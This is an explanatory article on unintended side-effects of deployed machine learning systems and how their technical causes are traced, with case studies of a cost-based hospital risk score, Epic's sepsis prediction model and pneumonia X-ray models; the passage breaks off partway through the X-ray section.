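# Side-effects of deployed machine learning systems and how their technical causes are traced

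## What a side-effect is and what it means to find its cause

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such programs recommend videos, help banks decide on loans and hold conversations, and they sometimes behave in ways their builders did not plan. In November 2025, for instance, staff at OpenAI found that the company's chat program, ChatGPT, was using the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of a new model, GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no failing test or odd training statistic pointed to a change that could explain the increase.

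A side-effect is a consequence of a system's design or operation that its builders did not intend. It may be harmful, harmless or merely odd. Researchers who study software agents also use narrower, formal definitions. The term is broader than "bug" because many side-effects appear even when every part of the system does what it was built to do. In those cases, finding the cause means going back through the steps used to build the system.

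### The stages of a machine learning system

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) follow an imaginary loan-approval system from data collection to its use by a lender and identify seven sources of harm. They call each one a "bias", mainly because others already use the word. They use it for any distinct way the process can go wrong, whether or not prejudice is involved.

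The builders first choose a target. A bank wants to know who is creditworthy, but nobody can record creditworthiness directly, so the builders use something they can record, such as whether a person repaid an earlier loan. This is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the builders care about. Measurement bias arises when the proxy is inaccurate, or more accurate for some people than for others. The makers of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, used arrests to measure crime. Police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct produces more arrests there, and the score wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

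The builders then collect data on past applicants, recording features (income, occupation, number of credit cards) and a label, here "repaid" or "did not repay", for each one. Representation bias means that the sample contains too little of some part of the population. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, was meant to cover all natural images, but about 45% of its photographs came from the United States and 1% from China. Models trained on it did markedly worse on some pictures from Pakistan and India, including pictures of bridegrooms. Even a sample that matches its population perfectly can cause problems. A model that learns word meanings from ordinary text will associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, because the text contains those associations. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias.

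Training turns the examples into a model. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Write *f* for the function, *w* for the weights, *x*ᵢ for the features of applicant *i* and *y*ᵢ for the label. Training searches for the weights that make the average error small:

minimise over *w*: (1/*n*) Σᵢ error( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ )

Anything the builders care about but leave out of the labels, the features or the error formula has no influence on the result. The choice of formula and model size also affects the result. When engineers shrink a model to save memory, it keeps what helps with frequent cases and loses accuracy on rare ones, which is an instance of learning bias. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one function to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, researchers who hired local people to read tweets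 by gang-involved young people in Chicago learned that some phrases that seemed aggressive were a local rapper's lyrics.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several rounds of training for chat models. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program gives them scores, called the reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Suresh and Guttag's point about measurement in models that predict labels also applies here, because a reward is a recorded quantity that stands in for something nobody can record, such as helpfulness.

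Evaluation is a fixed test of the model's behaviour, usually before release. With 1,000 past applicants, the loan team might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions and hold back 300 for a final test. Those 300 come from the same source as the rest, so the test cannot show how next year's applicants will differ from past ones. Public test sets can also underrepresent some groups, which is a form of evaluation bias. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common set of faces and 4.4% in another. A program that failed on every one of them could still score 95.6% on the second set.

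Deployment means using a model on real people, data or machines, usually as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A developer may also shape the answers with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to a language model before the user's first message. In the loan case, the system also includes an employee who reads the score and decides what to do with it. Suresh and Guttag use the term "deployment bias" for cases where people use a model for a problem it was not built to solve, such as when courts use predictions of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence.

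After release, the builders monitor the system, collect complaints and usage figures, and update the model, often by more fine-tuning. None of the seven biases belongs to this stage alone, but Suresh and Guttag stress that the whole process is circular, because decisions based on a model change the world that the next data come from. In one of their examples, a factory that inspectors watch more closely records more mistakes and so is inspected even more. A feedback loop like this can also form between systems that were built separately. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes a hypothetical case in which two investment companies' stock-market models react to each other's trades.

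The seven categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag admit, and they cover only harm, so a quirk such as a model's fondness for goblins would probably not count. They are most useful as a list of places to look for a cause, and identifying which of them was at work in a given case takes further evidence.

### Errors, side-effects and indirect effects

If the loan system turns down one applicant who would have repaid, that is an error on one input. Every statistical predictor makes some errors like this, and the final test gives the builders a rough idea of how many to expect. A systematic side-effect recurs in a pattern, as when the system keeps turning down reliable applicants from one town because the data contained few people from there. The system still works as built, because training found weights that fit the data it had. If rejected applicants then borrow from lenders who charge more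 and fall into debt, that is an indirect effect, which happens through human decisions outside the software.

A single refusal looks the same whether it is a stray error or part of a pattern. Only comparing rates over many cases can distinguish the two, which is why so much of the evidence about side-effects consists of counts. A mistake in the software around a model can also shift thousands of answers in one direction, and from outside the pattern may look just like something the model learned.

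Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, make a related distinction between first-order risks, which are the ways a system can fail because of choices in its design, and second-order risks, which are the effects of those failures on people, organisations and the environment. In one of their examples, a property company's automated system bought over 6,000 houses based on poor price forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the company lost more than $420 million. A competitor that kept people in charge of the decisions was relatively unharmed. The size of the loss therefore depended both on the poor forecasts and on how much freedom the company had given the system to act on them.

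They then argue that dealing with the first-order risks will naturally reduce the second-order ones. That is often true, but one of their own examples is an exception. If private self-driving cars become convenient enough, passengers may leave public transport for them and put more vehicles on the road. This can happen even when the cars work well, so an investigator who looks only for malfunctions will miss indirect effects of this kind.

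### Why ordinary debugging fits badly

To fix an ordinary software bug, a programmer reproduces it, reads the code to find the faulty line, corrects that line and runs the program again. Each of these steps is harder in a machine learning system.

Reading helps less because the behaviour lies in the weights, which are numbers rather than instructions, and researchers still understand the inner workings of large models poorly. Engineers also seldom have a full specification to check the behaviour against because, as Sculley and colleagues point out, they turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic. These systems do contain a lot of readable code. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may consist of at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest connecting the parts. But faults in that code are easy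 to overlook. Tan and colleagues note that deep learning systems, which are built from many-layered networks, often fail silently and keep working despite such faults.

Reproducing a fault is harder because outputs vary. A chat model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Faults in the machinery may also be intermittent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that at first affected 0.8% of requests to one version of its chat model, Claude. If every request had run that risk independently, an engineer who sent a prompt 100 times would have had about a 45% chance of missing the fault (0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45), and would have needed about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the engineer might not have recognised it, because a bad answer can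 also result from the random choice of words.

Correcting one thing and leaving the rest alone is the step that suffers most. Sculley and colleagues call the problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A small case shows how it works. Let a model predict a repayment score from income *x*₁ and years in the present job *x*₂:

score = 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + constant

Suppose *x*₂ rises on average by 0.5 for each unit of *x*₁, as it might if people who stay in a job earn more. If the engineers drop *x*₂ and refit the model by least squares (the standard method, which minimises the squared errors), the weight on income becomes 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Income itself has not changed, but its weight now also reflects what income indicates about time in the job. Weights shift in a similar but less simple way when engineers add a feature, alter the mix of training data or adjust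 a setting.

Investigators would most like to use ablation, which removes one component or change to see whether the behaviour goes away. Because of entanglement, if the model has to be retrained afterwards, everything else adjusts too, and the result combines the effect of that adjustment with the effect of the removal. Most investigators also cannot afford to repeat the full training of a leading chat model for each suspected cause, since building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

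### What counts as a technical cause

A technical cause is a difference whose removal would have prevented the effect. Identifying one requires a comparison, for example between this month's version and last month's, or between two models that differ only in one reward signal. Without a comparison, almost anything would qualify, and even OpenAI's decision to release a chat model would count as a cause of that model's use of the word "goblin". The definition also distinguishes removing a cause from suppressing its effect. When OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its programming tool, the word became rarer, but the instruction did not remove the learned habit.

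Suresh and Guttag illustrate the idea with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that the training data has too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model. Its results for women improve. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants and seldom recommends women. He also adds data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates and the new data contains the same prejudice. In both cases, adding data tested whether a shortage of examples caused the problem. Although the symptoms were similar, the results supported that explanation for the medical model and counted against it for the hiring model.

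Most side-effects have more than one cause in this sense: a trigger, a mechanism and the conditions that let the effect through. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that replaces its old product numbers with new ones but leaves both in its model to ease the change. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions go wrong. The deletion is the trigger. The mechanism is the model's continued reliance on the old numbers for some products. One condition is that there was no check on which inputs the model still depended on. Restoring the deleted code would correct the predictions, but the model would still rely on the old numbers and there would still be no check.

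Investigators who stop at the trigger can make the wrong repair. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround from the code that selects Claude's next word, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been masking a deeper fault in another piece of software, and the company's evaluations were too noisy to show the damage. Removing a suspected fault to see whether the effect stops can also mislead. If two faults are each enough to produce the effect, removing only one changes nothing, and an investigator who tests them one at a time may wrongly rule out both.

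### Four questions for every case

Tracing a side-effect requires knowing what the builders intended, what they tested, and what happened instead. The builders' intent determines what counts as a side-effect, and identifying it often reveals the proxy they settled for. A behaviour that no evaluation measured could go unnoticed even if the system passed every test, but one that appeared in testing and was still present at release suggests a decision rather than a gap in knowledge. Investigators also need to establish how often the behaviour occurred and whom it affected, so that they can distinguish a pattern from stray errors, and the system's own behaviour from people's responses to it.

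The strength of the evidence for a cause depends on how the cause was traced. An experiment in which the effect disappears when the suspected cause is removed is stronger evidence than a correlation in the records, and a correlation is stronger than a plausible story. It also matters who traced the cause, because outsiders can repeat an analysis only when they have the data and the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed and evaluated. For many commercial systems, outsiders have only the company's account, which may be impossible to check even if it is detailed and candid.

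## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used risk score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They traced the difference to the score's target, which was the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's illness. Their paper does not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum.

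### What the score took in and how the hospital used it

The score used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race.

The hospital in the study used two cut-offs. It automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

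Ideally, a hospital would give extra care to the patients who would benefit most from it. This benefit is hard to estimate because it requires comparing how each patient would do with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Future need is not in the data either, so the developers predicted future cost as a proxy for it.

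There were good reasons to choose cost. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, and one aim of the programme was to save money. Cost data is also easy to get. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that many datasets contain it and that it needs no cleaning. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it measured how accurately they predicted cost, so a score could do well even if it was a poor measure of who was ill.

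### How an accurate cost model ranks equally ill patients differently

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 live near a clinic and 100 live far away. The two groups are equally ill. Patients nearby receive $2,000 of care a year for each chronic condition, while those far away miss some appointments and receive $1,500. Neither illness nor spending changes from year to year, so a model can predict next year's cost perfectly by repeating this year's.

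| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Predicted cost, near | Predicted cost, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 20 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | 30 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 2 or fewer | 40 | $4,000 or less | $3,000 or less |

The programme has 40 places. If the hospital ranks patients by predicted cost, it takes the 30 nearby patients with four or five conditions and then the 10 distant patients with five, so the distant group gets a quarter of the places. If the hospital ranks patients by number of conditions, it takes all 20 patients with five conditions and half of the 40 with four. If it chose among those 40 at random, the distant group would on average get half of the places.

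Every cost prediction in the example is exactly right, so checking the predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem. It shows only when someone compares how ill patients with the same score are. At a predicted cost of $6,000, a nearby patient has three conditions and a distant patient has four.

The model never received anyone's address and did not need one, because last year's bills already reflected the missed appointments. Similarly, leaving race out of the real score did not prevent a racial difference. According to *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), Black and White patients with identical medical histories received identical scores. But equally ill patients have different histories if one has received less care than the other.

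Adding information can even make things worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a condition under which a model would do better without a particular input. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *Z* the input in question and *X* the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome, or at worst does not increase it, whenever

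sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*)

In other words, among people who are alike on the other inputs, *Z* rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Distance from the clinic could meet this condition if costs in the example varied somewhat from year to year. Among patients with the same bill last year, those who live far away would tend to be sicker. They would also tend to cost less next year, because their group costs less on average. Adding distance would then make the prediction more accurate for cost but a worse guide to illness.

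### Tracing the cause

Obermeyer and his colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured. For each patient and year, they had the risk score, insurance claims and medical record, including laboratory results.

Comparing average scores would have told them little. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th, although Black patients had 1.90 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 1.20. The researchers instead asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same outcomes. For a score *R* and an outcome *Y*, they took the absence of bias to mean

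E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

where E is the average. A score that meets this condition is equally well calibrated for both groups on that outcome.

The researchers first compared how ill Black and White patients were at the same risk score, and found a large gap. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically referred patients to the care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients with the same scores also had higher blood pressure, more severe anaemia, and worse blood sugar control and kidney function. These measurements are important because, unlike a count of conditions, they don't depend on whether a doctor has made a diagnosis. The researchers also checked that the programme had not changed patients' health enough to distort the comparison.

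To show how much the difference affected who was selected, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a model has to predict. The 46.5% therefore indicates the size of the disparity rather than the result that a better model would produce.

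The researchers then repeated the comparison with cost as the outcome and found that Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. This counts against another possible explanation, that the developers had too few Black patients in their data to make good predictions for them, because such a shortage should have made the cost predictions for Black patients inaccurate.

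Black patients cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year) because they were sicker. But they cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

The study could not determine why less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. It suggests several possible reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and child care, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. It cites a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Any of these reasons would make cost understate Black patients' illness, so the score's bias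 can be traced to its use of cost without knowing which reason matters most.

Finally, the researchers changed the target. They trained three new models in the same way, without race, on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

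| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three did reasonably well on every outcome. The racial make-up of the selected group varied much more, and the Black share nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

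### Why the diagnosis is firm

Like Suresh and Guttag's imaginary researchers, Obermeyer's team tested its explanation by retraining. The three models differed only in the target they predicted, so the target must have caused the difference in which patients they selected. The earlier comparisons showed that the cost predictions were accurate but that cost understated Black patients' illness, which explains how the target had this effect.

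Obermeyer and his colleagues took no money from the system's developer and contacted the company only after finishing their analysis. The company then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The effect was therefore not limited to one hospital's records, unlike the clues that some medical models pick up from the hospital where an image was taken.

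The researchers first suggested that the company keep its data, inputs and training process but replace the target with an index that combined health and cost. This change reduced the excess in the company's own model from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a drop of 84%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health and the measure of success counted illnesses.

Few outside investigators could do this work, because it requires knowing the model's inputs and target, having its score for each patient, and linking those scores to later costs and to medical records the model did not use. Investigators with only the scores could not have measured the disparity in health, and they would have had to guess at the cause without knowing the target. Even this team did not have the company's national training data. It used its own cost model as a substitute for the commercial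 one and depended on the company's cooperation for the 84% figure.

The original records are confidential, but the researchers released their code and a synthetic dataset of artificial patients with statistical patterns similar to those of the real ones, so others can repeat much of the analysis.

### Objections to the study and the remedy

UnitedHealth did not dispute the measurements. It told the Star Tribune that the study had confirmed the model to be highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do." That statement supports the diagnosis that the score predicted cost instead of illness. Whether the resulting disparity was a side-effect depends on whose intention counts, since predicting cost has this effect only when somebody uses the prediction to find the sickest patients. The disparity was a side-effect if judged by the score's stated purpose, which, according to Obermeyer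 and his colleagues, was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could direct help to them.

In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company added that the score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In the study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected little of the disparity, if any.

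Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked in the same article whether the fault lay with the tool or with how one medical centre used it. She said that good practice is to combine several kinds of information. The company's national analysis partly answers her question, because it found the same disparity in the scores themselves. It did not show what other hospitals did with those scores, so the effect on enrolment elsewhere is unknown. Burghard also said that the product was a rules-based system rather than artificial intelligence. The study describes it as an algorithm trained on a label, but the same argument would apply to hand-written rules chosen to predict cost.

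A more serious objection is that the replacement target counts only chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) notes that Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics. The paper describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, which was checked against data that included blood tests. The model underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A score trained on diagnosed conditions could therefore repeat some of the original problem. The count behind the 84% reduction also leaves out undiagnosed illness. If Black patients have more of it, both the original disparity and what remained after the change were larger than reported.

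Obermeyer and his colleagues accept that health has no single precise measure. Their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, as quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), advises developers to concentrate on the target because a model with a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. But Zanger-Tishler and his colleagues showed that when the target is imperfect, the choice of inputs can make the predictions better or worse. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes how developers who care mainly about cost can keep it as the target and add a fairness requirement to the formula that training minimises. None of these remedies would test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

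### What regulators, vendors and auditors did next

On 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or to stop using it. US Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to major insurers. The researchers had begun unpaid work with the developer on a better health measure, which they hoped would go into a later version.

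In written testimony to the Senate in February 2024, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He added that cost-based scores also disadvantage poorer, rural and less-educated patients, who likewise receive less care than they need. He proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the algorithms predict, which would stop developers from selling a prediction of cost as a prediction of "health needs". He also proposed that evaluators check the algorithms' accuracy on independent data, both overall and for protected groups.

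Official guidance has been more general. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* reports that in 2024 the federal agency in charge of Medicare told private Medicare insurers to make sure an algorithm would not introduce or worsen bias before using it. New York's financial regulator later issued a memo requiring insurers to test their use of AI and outside data for unfair discrimination, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The memo covers underwriting and pricing, whereas hospitals used the risk score to decide who was offered extra care.

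In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used the synthetic dataset to audit where the score goes wrong. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted the records into five groups of medically similar patients. Across all records, the predictions were accurate on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But in the sickest group, which held a third of the records, they were 0.78 conditions too low on average, and in the other four groups they were too high. A model trained to predict the number of conditions had no detectable error in any group.

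The audit also suggests that the racial disparity had two parts. First, the score understated illness among the sickest patients of both races, and that group included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients' records. Second, within that group, the score understated Black patients' illness more than White patients'. Because the records were artificial and hospitals never used the score to predict how many conditions a patient had, these figures are better evidence of the pattern than of its exact size in real patients.

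## Medical models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

The cost-based risk score failed because its developers chose a poor target. A model can have a sensible target, such as whether a patient has a particular illness, and still depend on the wrong inputs. Medical data contains traces of the hospital's own work, such as an order for a blood test or a metal marker that a technician places beside a patient for an X-ray. These traces can predict illness very well in past records. But the doctor who ordered a test already knows about the order, and one hospital's markers don't help predict disease at another.

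### A sepsis warning that came after the doctors' suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to predict which patients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

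The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a risk. Epic developed it with data on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and the software alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had not supplied any of the training data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect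 ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. Doctors had also recognised most of the cases it caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

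Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two sets of figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis differently from the researchers. Some of the gap therefore comes from the change of definition rather than of hospital.

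Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

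### Was the model relying on doctors' suspicion?

If the model mainly picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, it should do much worse before those signs appear in the record. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then took the model's highest score for each patient up to each of three points in time.

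| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The seemingly excellent result in the first row includes scores from after the sepsis had become apparent. The model did no better than guessing in the last row, where a warning would be most useful.

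Epic's model included antibiotics among its inputs, so it could have used treatment as evidence of illness. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said in a news release quoted by the trade publication Becker's that the researchers suspected some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". This problem, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs, is called label leakage.

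Another possible explanation for the decline is that less data is available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record when the first suspicious order arrived, and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so by this rough comparison more than half of the decline would have occurred without leakage.

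The way the researchers summarised each stay may have lowered the figures further. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours after admission, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Longer stays produce more scores and so more chances of a high one, which could help explain how a model can fall slightly below 0.5.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that the model added little to what Michigan's doctors already knew, and weaker evidence about why. The researchers did not retrain Epic's model without its antibiotic inputs and compare the two versions, which would have tested the reason more directly. Epic replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had reported that the model improved patients' outcomes. One such study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts, but it compared different periods and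 relied on billing codes. If staff on the lookout for sepsis recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that replaced the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also train it on their own records. According to Becker's, Epic switched from its old definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when the company developed the first model.

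The new version ranks patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted the model to their own patients. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while that of the old model, running in the background on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

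Because both versions scored the same patients, differences between hospitals cannot explain the improvement. But Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time, so the comparison does not show which change helped. The researchers also judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train only the new one.

False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

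Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, obtained an AUROC of 0.89 with a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They reported no significant decline when only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis were counted. That holds for scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order. A second measure, which reflects how many flagged patients have sepsis, rose under the lactate restriction, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the information available. The new model still uses records of medicines given, and these results do not rule out some dependence on doctors' actions.

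The new target also depends on what doctors do. Under the version of Sepsis-3 used in these studies, a patient counts as septic only if someone has ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a case that every doctor missed is not labeled as sepsis. The labeled onset may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before Sepsis-3 would have marked the onset. A model can therefore give a warning before the labeled onset that is still later than a doctor would want.

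Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate a model per patient or per prediction. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version, without local training, on 31,951 stays near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86. With hourly checks of whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-patient method uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, but the highest score from the entire stay for everyone else. It therefore leaves out earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis.

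In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on X-rays because they can train their own models and choose the images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Nobody used these models on patients.

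The model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had the best result, with an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places. On images from Indiana, its AUROC was only 0.815.

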